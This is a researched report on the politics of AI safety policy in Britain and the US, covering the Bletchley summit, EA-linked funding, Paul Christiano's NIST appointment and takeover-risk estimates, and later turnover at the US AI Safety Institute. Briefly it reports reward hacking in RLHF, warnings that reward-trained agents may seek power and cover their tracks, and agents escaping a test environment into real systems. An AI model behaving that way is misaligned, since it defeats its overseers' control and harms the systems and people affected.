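A week before the summit, officials published a discussion paper that divided the risks in a similar way. Donelan later summarised its categories as misuse, loss of control and harms to society. Drawing on the paper, the House of Lords committee wrote that people might lose control by gradually handing decisions to systems they do not understand, or that a system might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. The committee also cited the paper's range of forecasts, in which some surveys put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 per cent, while other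 respondents thought it unlikely and were not worried. In a companion paper, the government's science office wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but that many experts considered one very unlikely.

The main agreement was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including China and the United States, supported along with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) notes that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, where it posed significant risks. The signatories named fairness, bias, privacy, data protection, human rights and accountability among the matters that needed attention, and affirmed that "all of these issues are critically important".

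The signatories then turned to frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) had reported that Sunak was lobbying other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded, but the Declaration does not contain the terms "extinction", "existential" or "artificial general intelligence".

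The Declaration's signatories mostly welcomed work under way in other forums on risks such as bias and privacy. For frontier AI, they agreed their own programme to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies based on it, and support an international research network. This fits White's explanation about avoiding duplication, but it also supports the critics' complaint that the summit acknowledged present harms while directing new work at frontier risks. The summit's most concrete result was an agreement between several countries and companies that governments would test the next generation of frontier models before release.

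### What critics objected to

In an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, more than 100 organisations and experts called the summit a missed opportunity. They argued that he had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving a few companies a privileged place, and had concentrated on speculative risks from those companies' own products. The Trades Union Congress and two digital-rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated the letter. *Wired* headlined its article on the preparations "Britain's Big AI Summit Is a Doom-Obsessed Mess".

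Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of automated decisions, made a more detailed case after the summit in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*. He accepted that governments should consider novel dangers, including speculative ones, but objected to how Britain had used its influence. He argued that catastrophic risk already had rich funders, famous advocates and plenty of press coverage, while people harmed by welfare or policing software had little power to be heard. He compared the €113 million that technology companies spent in a year on lobbying the EU with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main philanthropic funds spent on civil-society AI advocacy.

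Donelan had argued on a *Politico* podcast that nobody had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". Marsh disagreed, saying that well-resourced organisations were already doing it. Donelan may have been talking about governments, which had never held a summit on frontier risks, and Marsh about the private groups and companies that had studied them for years. Marsh did see some value in the summit's outcome, because he thought government testing before release could help Europe enforce its AI law, under which companies might otherwise assess themselves.

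US Vice-President Kamala Harris challenged the summit's emphasis in a speech at the US embassy in London on its first day. She described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images, and asked whether such harms were not "existential" for them. She also said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten humanity's existence, and she wanted the term "AI safety" to cover the full range of risks. In the same speech, she announced that the United States would set up its own safety institute. Her office had also helped get civil-society leaders invited to Bletchley, according to an anonymous source quoted by ITPro Today.

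Critics in the technology industry mostly worried about competition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the House of Lords committee that governments should not let large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel" based on "speculative claims of AI risk". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that would hurt open-source rivals. Hassabis called the accusation preposterous. Both sides had money at stake. Meta gave its models away, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in companies that new rules might burden.

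Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made the claim about ideology most bluntly. It described politicians as actors in a drama invented by "followers of cranky, esoteric fringe ideologies", including effective altruism, and concluded, "The weirdos have captured Westminster." It said that money from Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried had made these ideas respectable. Their donations, which funded research and campaigning, did help the ideas spread, but they do not show who drew up the summit's programme.

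The UK government responded to the charge of exclusion by saying it had listened. Donelan had held a round table with civil-society groups before Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former diplomat, began formal talks with countries and AI companies. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government thanked the people it had consulted and claimed that their views had "helped shape the conversation". It published the final version of the document the day before delegates arrived, when the programme was already two weeks old.

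### What the Lords committee recommended

In February 2024 the House of Lords committee published the fullest official assessment of the policy change. It praised the summit as a significant achievement but concluded that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, had told the committee that ministers had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" and were neglecting skills and adoption. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, blamed large technology companies for what it considered a narrow summit agenda.

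The government's witnesses gave slightly different accounts. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, said the work had stayed balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. Lord Camrose, the AI minister, conceded that the government's tone had veered between innovation and risk, and hoped to give them equal emphasis in future. Hogarth saw "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and defended dealing with it before turning to the opportunities.

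The committee also called fears about existential risk exaggerated. It thought it almost certain that no existential catastrophe would happen within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. It took more seriously the smaller disasters it called "catastrophic", meaning events on the scale of 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in damage. It considered these unlikely within three years but could not rule them out, and it was troubled that nobody had agreed on warning signs. It therefore asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how such disasters might come about. That request is in some tension with the complaint that ministers were thinking too much about high-stakes safety.

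Its advice on capture is more relevant to the dispute over advisers. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry bends public policy to its own interests. The committee called this risk "real and growing" and also warned of groupthink, in which one school of thought becomes dominant and nobody challenges it systematically, citing parliamentary work on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war. The committee did not accuse effective altruists of groupthink, but the term describes the worry about effective altruism better than "conflict of interest" does, because groupthink can affect advisers who have no financial interest.

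It suggested several remedies:

- The government could appoint "red teams" to argue against proposed policies, and seek outside criticism.
- It could measure how new policies and standards affected competition.
- Officials could have more technical training, so that they relied less on outside experts.
- Ministers should consult publicly on technical standards and benchmarks.
- The institute should have advisers from beyond the security field, including ethicists and social scientists.

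Donelan accepted the call for a wider range of expertise in April 2024. She wrote that the institute had hired 30 technical experts, was working with ethicists and researchers who study society, and would appoint more people who understood AI's social effects. She responded to concerns about capture by citing competition law, talks with open-source developers and declarations of interest. She did not take up the idea of red teams.

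The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote back that the government had not done enough to guard against capture in key public bodies, Computer Weekly reported. In her second letter, in May, Donelan argued that the government had brought technical expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality", citing a team with experience from leading AI companies. Hiring experts makes officials less dependent on outsiders, but it does little about groupthink if the new staff come from the same companies and share the same assumptions.

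### How much influence the advisers had

The advisers, except possibly Clifford, had little part in the decision to hold a summit on AI safety. In May and early June, Sunak heard from the AI companies, learned about Hinton and the extinction statement, and saw a diplomatic opening. Any one of these could have been enough, and none depended on the advisers' board, which did not yet exist.

The decision to focus on frontier AI came later, and more of the advisers could have influenced it. Even so, the government published its aims for the summit on 4 September, three days before it named the board, while Clifford and Black were running the preparations. Board members may have given private advice earlier, but the press investigations found no evidence that they did.

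The programme is the part of the summit that the board and the taskforce's researchers are most likely to have influenced. By mid-October the board had existed for more than five weeks, Krueger was helping to plan research, and the taskforce had a place in the opening session. The programme included loss of control, the specialty of Paul Christiano, the board member with the clearest EA ties. But Yoshua Bengio, Hassabis and Hogarth were also concerned about loss of control, so it would probably have been included without him. Someone on the British side also put bias, elections and inequality on the programme, which is evidence against an attempt to devote the summit to extinction risk.

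The wording of the Declaration also depended on other governments. Sunak pushed for the word "catastrophic", but a text that China, India and the United States could all accept was never going to follow one adviser's philosophy. The Lords committee examined Hogarth's investments but not the other advisers' beliefs. Downing Street's papers from April and May 2023, when Sunak was making up his mind, would do more to answer the question than any evidence about the board.

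## Did NIST staff revolt over Paul Christiano's appointment?

Some NIST employees probably objected when they learned in March 2024 that Paul Christiano was about to join the US AI Safety Institute, but there is no good evidence that they revolted. The claim of a revolt comes from one VentureBeat article with at least two anonymous sources. It was easy to believe because journalists and members of Congress had spent five months asking how money linked to effective altruism was reaching the people who shaped American AI policy.

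### Fellows paid with Open Philanthropy money

In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked funder, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay people who work in government, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows in Congress.

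The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for AI companies, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science Committee. Politico's list of offices with Horizon fellows did not include NIST.

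Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had such an interest, since it wanted Washington to prepare for catastrophic risks from AI. It also had links to companies that new laws would affect. It had given OpenAI a grant in 2017, one of its senior programme officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a licensing law would protect those two companies from smaller rivals, and that Congress would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy.

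Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. He also argued that rules for frontier models would cost the biggest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that described the fellowship as open to candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity", so the document suggests a preference for such candidates but does not amount to a test of belief.

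Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it did not show that any fellow had changed a bill. The senators' offices gave the standard reply that the senators made their own decisions. Some of Politico's broader claims were imprecise. It wrote that researchers affiliated with EA "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, though most of the British taskforce's advisory board had no reported EA tie. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website.

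Discussion of the subject continued into 2024, when Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to federal agencies about AI staff paid from outside the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quoted his fear that these fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". The newspaper also cautioned that two Biden officials' ties to an Open Philanthropy-funded think tank did not mean the donors were dictating anyone's opinions.

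### RAND, Biden's order and the House letter

The research non-profit RAND had a more direct connection with NIST. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study "potential risks from advanced AI", and in May another $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Politico called him a luminary of the EA community. In September he became one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

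On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 directed NIST to develop safety standards and required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. In December, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write the order. Cruz summarised Bordelon's findings in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. According to Cruz's summary, RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

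Cruz's letter is a hostile source. He linked RAND to what he called a censorship campaign and described NIST's safety standards as "woke". But the central fact, that RAND helped with the order, does not depend on him, because Matheny had acknowledged it days before the signing. Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. This suggests that RAND influenced the order's contents, though other experts may have been recommending the same things.

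NIST then began planning grants for outside research on AI safety, and RAND was a possible recipient. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. VentureBeat, drawing on a Politico report, said that they criticised the agency for lacking transparency and failing to announce a competitive process, and that the concern centred on RAND. VentureBeat gave no figure for the planned grant.

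The representatives doubted the whole field, writing that its findings were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) listed grants the representatives wanted NIST to avoid, such as those for research that used invalid tests or that companies would keep secret. They also asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would choose recipients. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), published by the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, one of the signatories, includes a longer extract. In it, the six warned that developing good tests for language models "could itself take years" and that NIST should not rush.

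Neither Nextgov nor Foushee quoted any passage about RAND or effective altruism, but the word "self-referential" fits a common complaint about EA-funded research, that a small group of people cite one another and share a donor.

NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a *Wired* article that AIPressRoom republished. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for evaluating and "red-teaming" AI models (attacking them to find weaknesses). *Wired* could not tell whether the request was a response to the letter.

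The worry about the grant would have been reasonable whatever RAND's staff believed, because an organisation that had helped draft a presidential order might then receive money, without competition, from the agency carrying out that order. The letter also fits poorly with the simplest account of EA influence, because the committee whose leaders wrote it had a Horizon fellow on its staff when Politico published its article two months earlier.

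### What VentureBeat reported

On 7 March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST faced "an internal crisis" over Christiano's expected appointment, and used the word "revolt" in its headline. The article made four claims about events inside the agency, some better supported than others.

| Claim | Support that VentureBeat gave |
|---|---|
| Staff members and scientists had threatened to resign | At least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" |
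| NIST had rushed Christiano through hiring, and nobody knew until that day | One of those sources |
| The appointment came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary | "Said to", with no source identified |
| Employees were outraged and feared for the institute's objectivity and integrity | No source identified |

Anonymity is normal in a story like this, since federal employees take a risk by criticising the secretary's choice to a reporter. It matters more that VentureBeat did not report how many people had threatened to resign, what jobs they did or whether they had put the threat in writing. It quoted no email or letter and did not quote either source directly. It asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment, but published before any of them replied.

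VentureBeat had been covering EA for some time and had written of a "widening web" of adherents in AI safety. Its March article said that "many say" the movement had become "cult-like". This coverage made VentureBeat a natural place for an unhappy NIST employee to take the story, and it may also have made VentureBeat more willing to believe it.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy non-profit, was the only named person who commented on the appointment. He considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that Biden's order asked NIST to do. On X he wrote that a quick hire deserved celebration because the order set such tight deadlines. But he told VentureBeat that he understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive. The agency had always done "methodical measurement research", he said, and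 was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider her choice if it made NIST's best scientists leave.

His remark about departures was conditional, so it does not corroborate the threats. His praise also needs qualifying, because Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science and his experience was in testing AI models, which is only half of what assessing AI and chemical weapons requires.

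Effective altruists who discussed the article online had doubts about it. One asked whether the anonymous sources worked at NIST, since VentureBeat had not said so. Another reasoned that a reporter with sources inside the agency would have mentioned it. That inference is weak because, as someone else pointed out, identifying the employer makes a leaker easier to find. A better objection was that the sources could have been two disgruntled people who were also the only ones threatening to leave, which would make "revolt" badly misleading. At least one participant still thought the report was more likely than not to be broadly correct. All of them may have wanted to protect the movement's reputation, but anyone can check their arguments against the article.

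Within a week, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* went further, describing "a mutiny brewing" at NIST. Its only source for this was VentureBeat. It also mentioned another possible cause of resentment. Schumer had announced up to $10 million for the new institute on the day of VentureBeat's report, while NIST as a whole was short of money.

### The appointment in April 2024

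Raimondo confirmed the appointment about six weeks later. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety. He would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities "of national security concern", and advise on reducing the risks.

Raimondo announced four other appointments at the same time:

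- Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies, became chief vision officer.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, a Commerce Department official and lawyer, became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff.
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, became a senior adviser and the main contact for civil-society groups.
- Mark Latonero, who had worked on AI policy at the White House and earlier at NIST, became head of international engagement.

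They joined Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, whose appointments the department had announced in February. Christiano was the only one of the five newcomers whose official biography included a job at an AI company. The department did not mention effective altruism in any of the biographies.

Raimondo defended the whole group, saying that the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" and that she had picked the best people in their fields. Locascio, whose staff had supposedly threatened to leave, said she was "very pleased" to welcome them and expected them to help establish the measurement science for safe AI. Neither addressed the reported objections, but officials rarely do in such announcements, so their silence is not evidence either way.

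Ars Technica published the most detailed news account, which Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted at length. Ars Technica called Christiano's research record impressive and reported a fear that NIST might encourage "non-scientific thinking" by hiring a so-called doomer. It described the staff opposition as "rumors" and VentureBeat's article as "controversial", so it evidently had no confirmation of its own six weeks after the first report.

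Other outlets omitted the caution. Fudzilla's *US AI Safety Institute hires a doomer to run things* (2024) stated as fact that NIST's staff "aren't happy with the choice". Its headline and Slashdot's also got Christiano's job wrong. Kelly ran the institute, and Christiano was one of several people under her.

### Christiano's career and his seat on Anthropic's trust

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). His best-known work there was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a model to behave as people want. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second model to give higher scores to answers people are likely to prefer. They then adjust the original model to produce answers that score well.

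RLHF helps chatbots follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, and it made the companies' products far more useful. Christiano, who has been called a "doomer," did much to make the technology work. The method also has a weakness that bears on his later fears, which is that a model trained for a high score may find ways to get it that its developers never intended.

After leaving OpenAI, he founded ARC. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) also credits him with launching "a leading initiative" to evaluate frontier models from outside the companies that build them. That group, METR, separated from ARC before he joined NIST. Few people had more experience in the work Raimondo appointed him to do.

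Christiano also had ties to Anthropic. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when they both worked at OpenAI and took part in the EA movement. He later sat with Matheny on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave up his seat in 2024 when he joined the institute.

VentureBeat did not mention the trust, although it was a more concrete problem than Christiano's philosophy. He was about to lead tests of frontier models while helping to oversee a company that made them. Even without a financial stake, a trustee may want the company to do well. His resignation removed the formal conflict but not the ties formed through years of friendship and shared work.

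### How "50 percent doom" became a forecast of extinction

The number associated with Christiano when he joined the government came from the *Bankless* podcast in 2023, where he said there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover". He then gave a broader estimate of "maybe" up to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. People misread these figures, so he published a longer list that year to explain them. The list was already public when journalists wrote about his appointment in 2024.

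| Outcome | Christiano's 2023 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not, but more advanced AI that they build does | 7% |
| **AI takeover in total** | **22%** |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Most people die, in total** | **20%** |
| **Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some way** | **46%** |

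His estimates for deaths and the 46 per cent figure cover the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave no date for that event in the list. The estimates also accounted for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a disaster.

The three totals overlap, so they cannot be added together. The 46 per cent consists of 22 per cent for takeover, 9 per cent for mass death from other causes, and 15 per cent for futures in which most people survive but humanity makes some other permanent mistake during a period of very rapid change, such as creating a lasting dystopia. Christiano also thought that AI systems might seize control and leave many people alive.

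Rounding 46 per cent to 50 is fair in a headline. Ars Technica reported a "50 percent chance AI development could end in 'doom'", with the last word in quotation marks, and also printed the lower figure for takeover. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted the 50/50 remark too, but called Christiano a "former AI doomer", though he had not renounced his estimates. The main error was replacing "doom" with extinction. The Daily Beast gave his forecast as a "50/50" chance of AI "wiping out humanity", and Fudzilla did the same. He put the chance that most people would die at 20 per cent, and only about half of that involved an AI takeover.

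The reports also left out his warnings that the figures were imprecise. He described them as best guesses, said that he might answer 33 per cent on one day and 66 on another, and told readers to treat each number as having half a significant figure. He wrote that only the 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his daily work, and he did not advise anyone to defer even to that.

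Christiano's forecast of a one-in-five chance that most people die is still alarming. A scientist who distrusted the 50 per cent figure would have had the same objection to 20 per cent, and the caveat that his numbers had only half a significant figure would hardly have reassured a measurement scientist. The critics misquoted how likely he thought extinction was, but they were right that he thought AI might cause a catastrophe.

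He has since become more worried about the near future. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. He feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and improve very quickly. He also warned that training agents to maximize reward could motivate them to seek power and cover their tracks.

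Ten weeks later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he had been impressed by hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. The headline again made him sound more precise than he had been, since he was only comparing orders of magnitude.

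The difference between Christiano's 2023 and 2026 figures does not measure how far his opinion has moved, because they cover different periods. The 2023 figures start from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that might be, while the 2026 figures cover fixed periods from the day he gave them.

### Who resigned, and what the evidence supports

Nobody is publicly known to have resigned from NIST over Christiano. Ars Technica, writing after the appointment, reported only alleged threats to resign. Axios and Financial News reviewed his career in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and neither mentioned staff resigning over him. A scientist could have left quietly and given another reason. But if several senior staff had left in protest, the outlets that had already written about a mutiny would probably have reported it, and none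 did.

Christiano kept a role at the institute after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation described him as a senior technical adviser there, with experience under two administrations. Reports differ on his status after that. Axios described his role in the past tense, and Financial News wrote that he had left the institute but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. The foundation's account is probably the best, because it published the terms of his continuing job, under which he would take no part in government matters related to OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

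By November he was head of ARC, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, described him as "previously" the institute's head of AI safety. He had therefore left that post, but none of these accounts gives the date. The later restriction on evaluations also means he could no longer do the work Raimondo had hired him to do.

VentureBeat reported the appointment about six weeks before the department announced it, so at least one of its sources knew what was happening inside the government. That makes it likely that somebody at NIST really was angry. Staff also had plausible reasons to be angry, since their agency is devoted to careful measurement and was about to bring in Christiano, who is well known for forecasting catastrophe, reportedly because the secretary wanted him and without warning them.

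A source who knows about a hire may still exaggerate how colleagues feel about it. "Revolt" implies that the objectors were numerous, included NIST's leading scientists and acted together, but no public evidence shows any of this. Raimondo may have personally pushed the appointment through, but this is unproven. She announced and defended it, but a commerce secretary would have done the same for a candidate NIST had chosen itself.

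## Why did the White House remove Collin Burns, and how did it come to attack effective altruism?

The White House reportedly removed Collin Burns as director of the US institute in April 2026, after four days, because he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department says it chose someone else while it was still bringing him in. Neither account gives effective altruism (EA) as a reason, but the defence secretary had already used the movement's name to insult Anthropic. In September 2026, when prominent people in the industry were calling for slower AI development, the administration began a public campaign against EA.

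### Burns's four days

Burns was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, The Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News, in *Third AI leader out in a year*, also attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic and said he had held the job for four days.

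The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published the department's side on 23 April. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the department had picked Burns, then selected Chris Fall while Burns was "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The site corrected its article, which had originally said Burns would leave the institute.

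In both accounts, the Commerce Department chose Burns and then replaced him almost at once. They differ on whether he had really started. The department gave no reason for changing its mind, so its account does not contradict the Post's on why he was replaced. Burns's last job would have been on any CV, so if the Post's account is right, either the department chose him without the White House looking closely, or someone there objected late.

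Paul Christiano's case also suggests that EA was not the issue. His ties to the movement are well documented, and he had sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, yet he kept a role at the institute after President Trump returned to office. By then he was an adviser, a much less visible role than director. Still, if the administration had been removing effective altruists from the institute in April 2026, he would have been an obvious candidate.

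### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic had been arguing with the administration in public since October 2025. That month Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk calling advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant the company was frightening people to win rules that would hurt its smaller rivals.

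404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts that Anthropic had opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. It had also backed SB 53, a California law that makes AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish their safety protocols. Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, and accused it of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states.

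Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company had not supported SB 53 until the bill's sponsors exempted all but the biggest developers. That is a good reply to the complaint about start-ups, at least for this law, but a weaker reply to the broader suspicion, common among the industry's critics, that talk of dangerous AI makes a company's products seem more powerful. 404 Media shared some of that suspicion but thought Sacks was a poor messenger, since he had gone to work for the president and was using that position to influence AI policy.

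The dispute escalated sharply in February 2026 over military contracts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) noted that the government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries.

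Hegseth explained himself in a long post on X, which a user of the EA movement's online forum copied out under the title *Department of War*. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to force the military into submission, and called its terms of service "defective altruism". The two uses Anthropic had refused have little to do with beliefs particular to effective altruists. Many people who have never thought about AGI object to mass surveillance. Hegseth was using the movement's name for any ethical limit a technology company places on the armed forces.

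Burns had therefore come from a company that the administration had blacklisted two months earlier. But the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cited. Six days after Mitchell's article, Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) described draft guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain label. So the White House was looking for a way to use Anthropic's models within days of reportedly rejecting Burns for having worked there.

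A narrower objection to Burns would have been easier to defend. The director oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a recent Anthropic employee might favour the company. No official is known to have made that argument in public.

### Chris Fall and the vacancy since July

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. When the Commerce Department named him the institute's "next Director" in April, it praised his "scientific leadership".

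His short term included another fight with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was in charge and that Fall held technical meetings in Washington. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said that the institute's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*).

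Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*), but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). The department had not mentioned this in its April statement to Mitchell, so the explanation may have been an afterthought. It may also be true, since the department had needed to replace Burns quickly.

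Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had led all of NIST for less than three weeks, became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November ABC News reported that the institute still had none and had stopped publishing its research. By then officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The department had not announced a new director by early December.

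Journalists disagree on how many directors the administration has lost. Straight Arrow News counted Fall as the third in about a year, while MeriTalk counted Fall as the second to resign in three months. Both totals include Burns, who, according to the department, had not finished joining.

### How "effective altruism" became a political charge

Sacks's October 2025 posts were about one company, but in November he extended the accusation to a whole movement. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks claimed public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by EA billionaires. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Sam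 Bankman-Fried and Skype's Jaan Tallinn, and found that Open Philanthropy had given by far the most.

Effective altruists do not deny that the movement's donors have spent heavily on AI risk. Sacks had much weaker evidence that the money had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. Many differences between the two countries other than American philanthropists' spending could explain that gap.

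Suspicion of effective altruism spread on the right during 2026. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, led Humans First, a group that published a letter calling for careful regulation of AI. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a campaign that effective altruists had started. The question implied that conservatives would think less of the campaign if effective altruists were behind it.

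Events that summer made the argument urgent. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into real systems. A week later, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. By mid-September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were giving loud public warnings, and several prominent figures had called for slower development.

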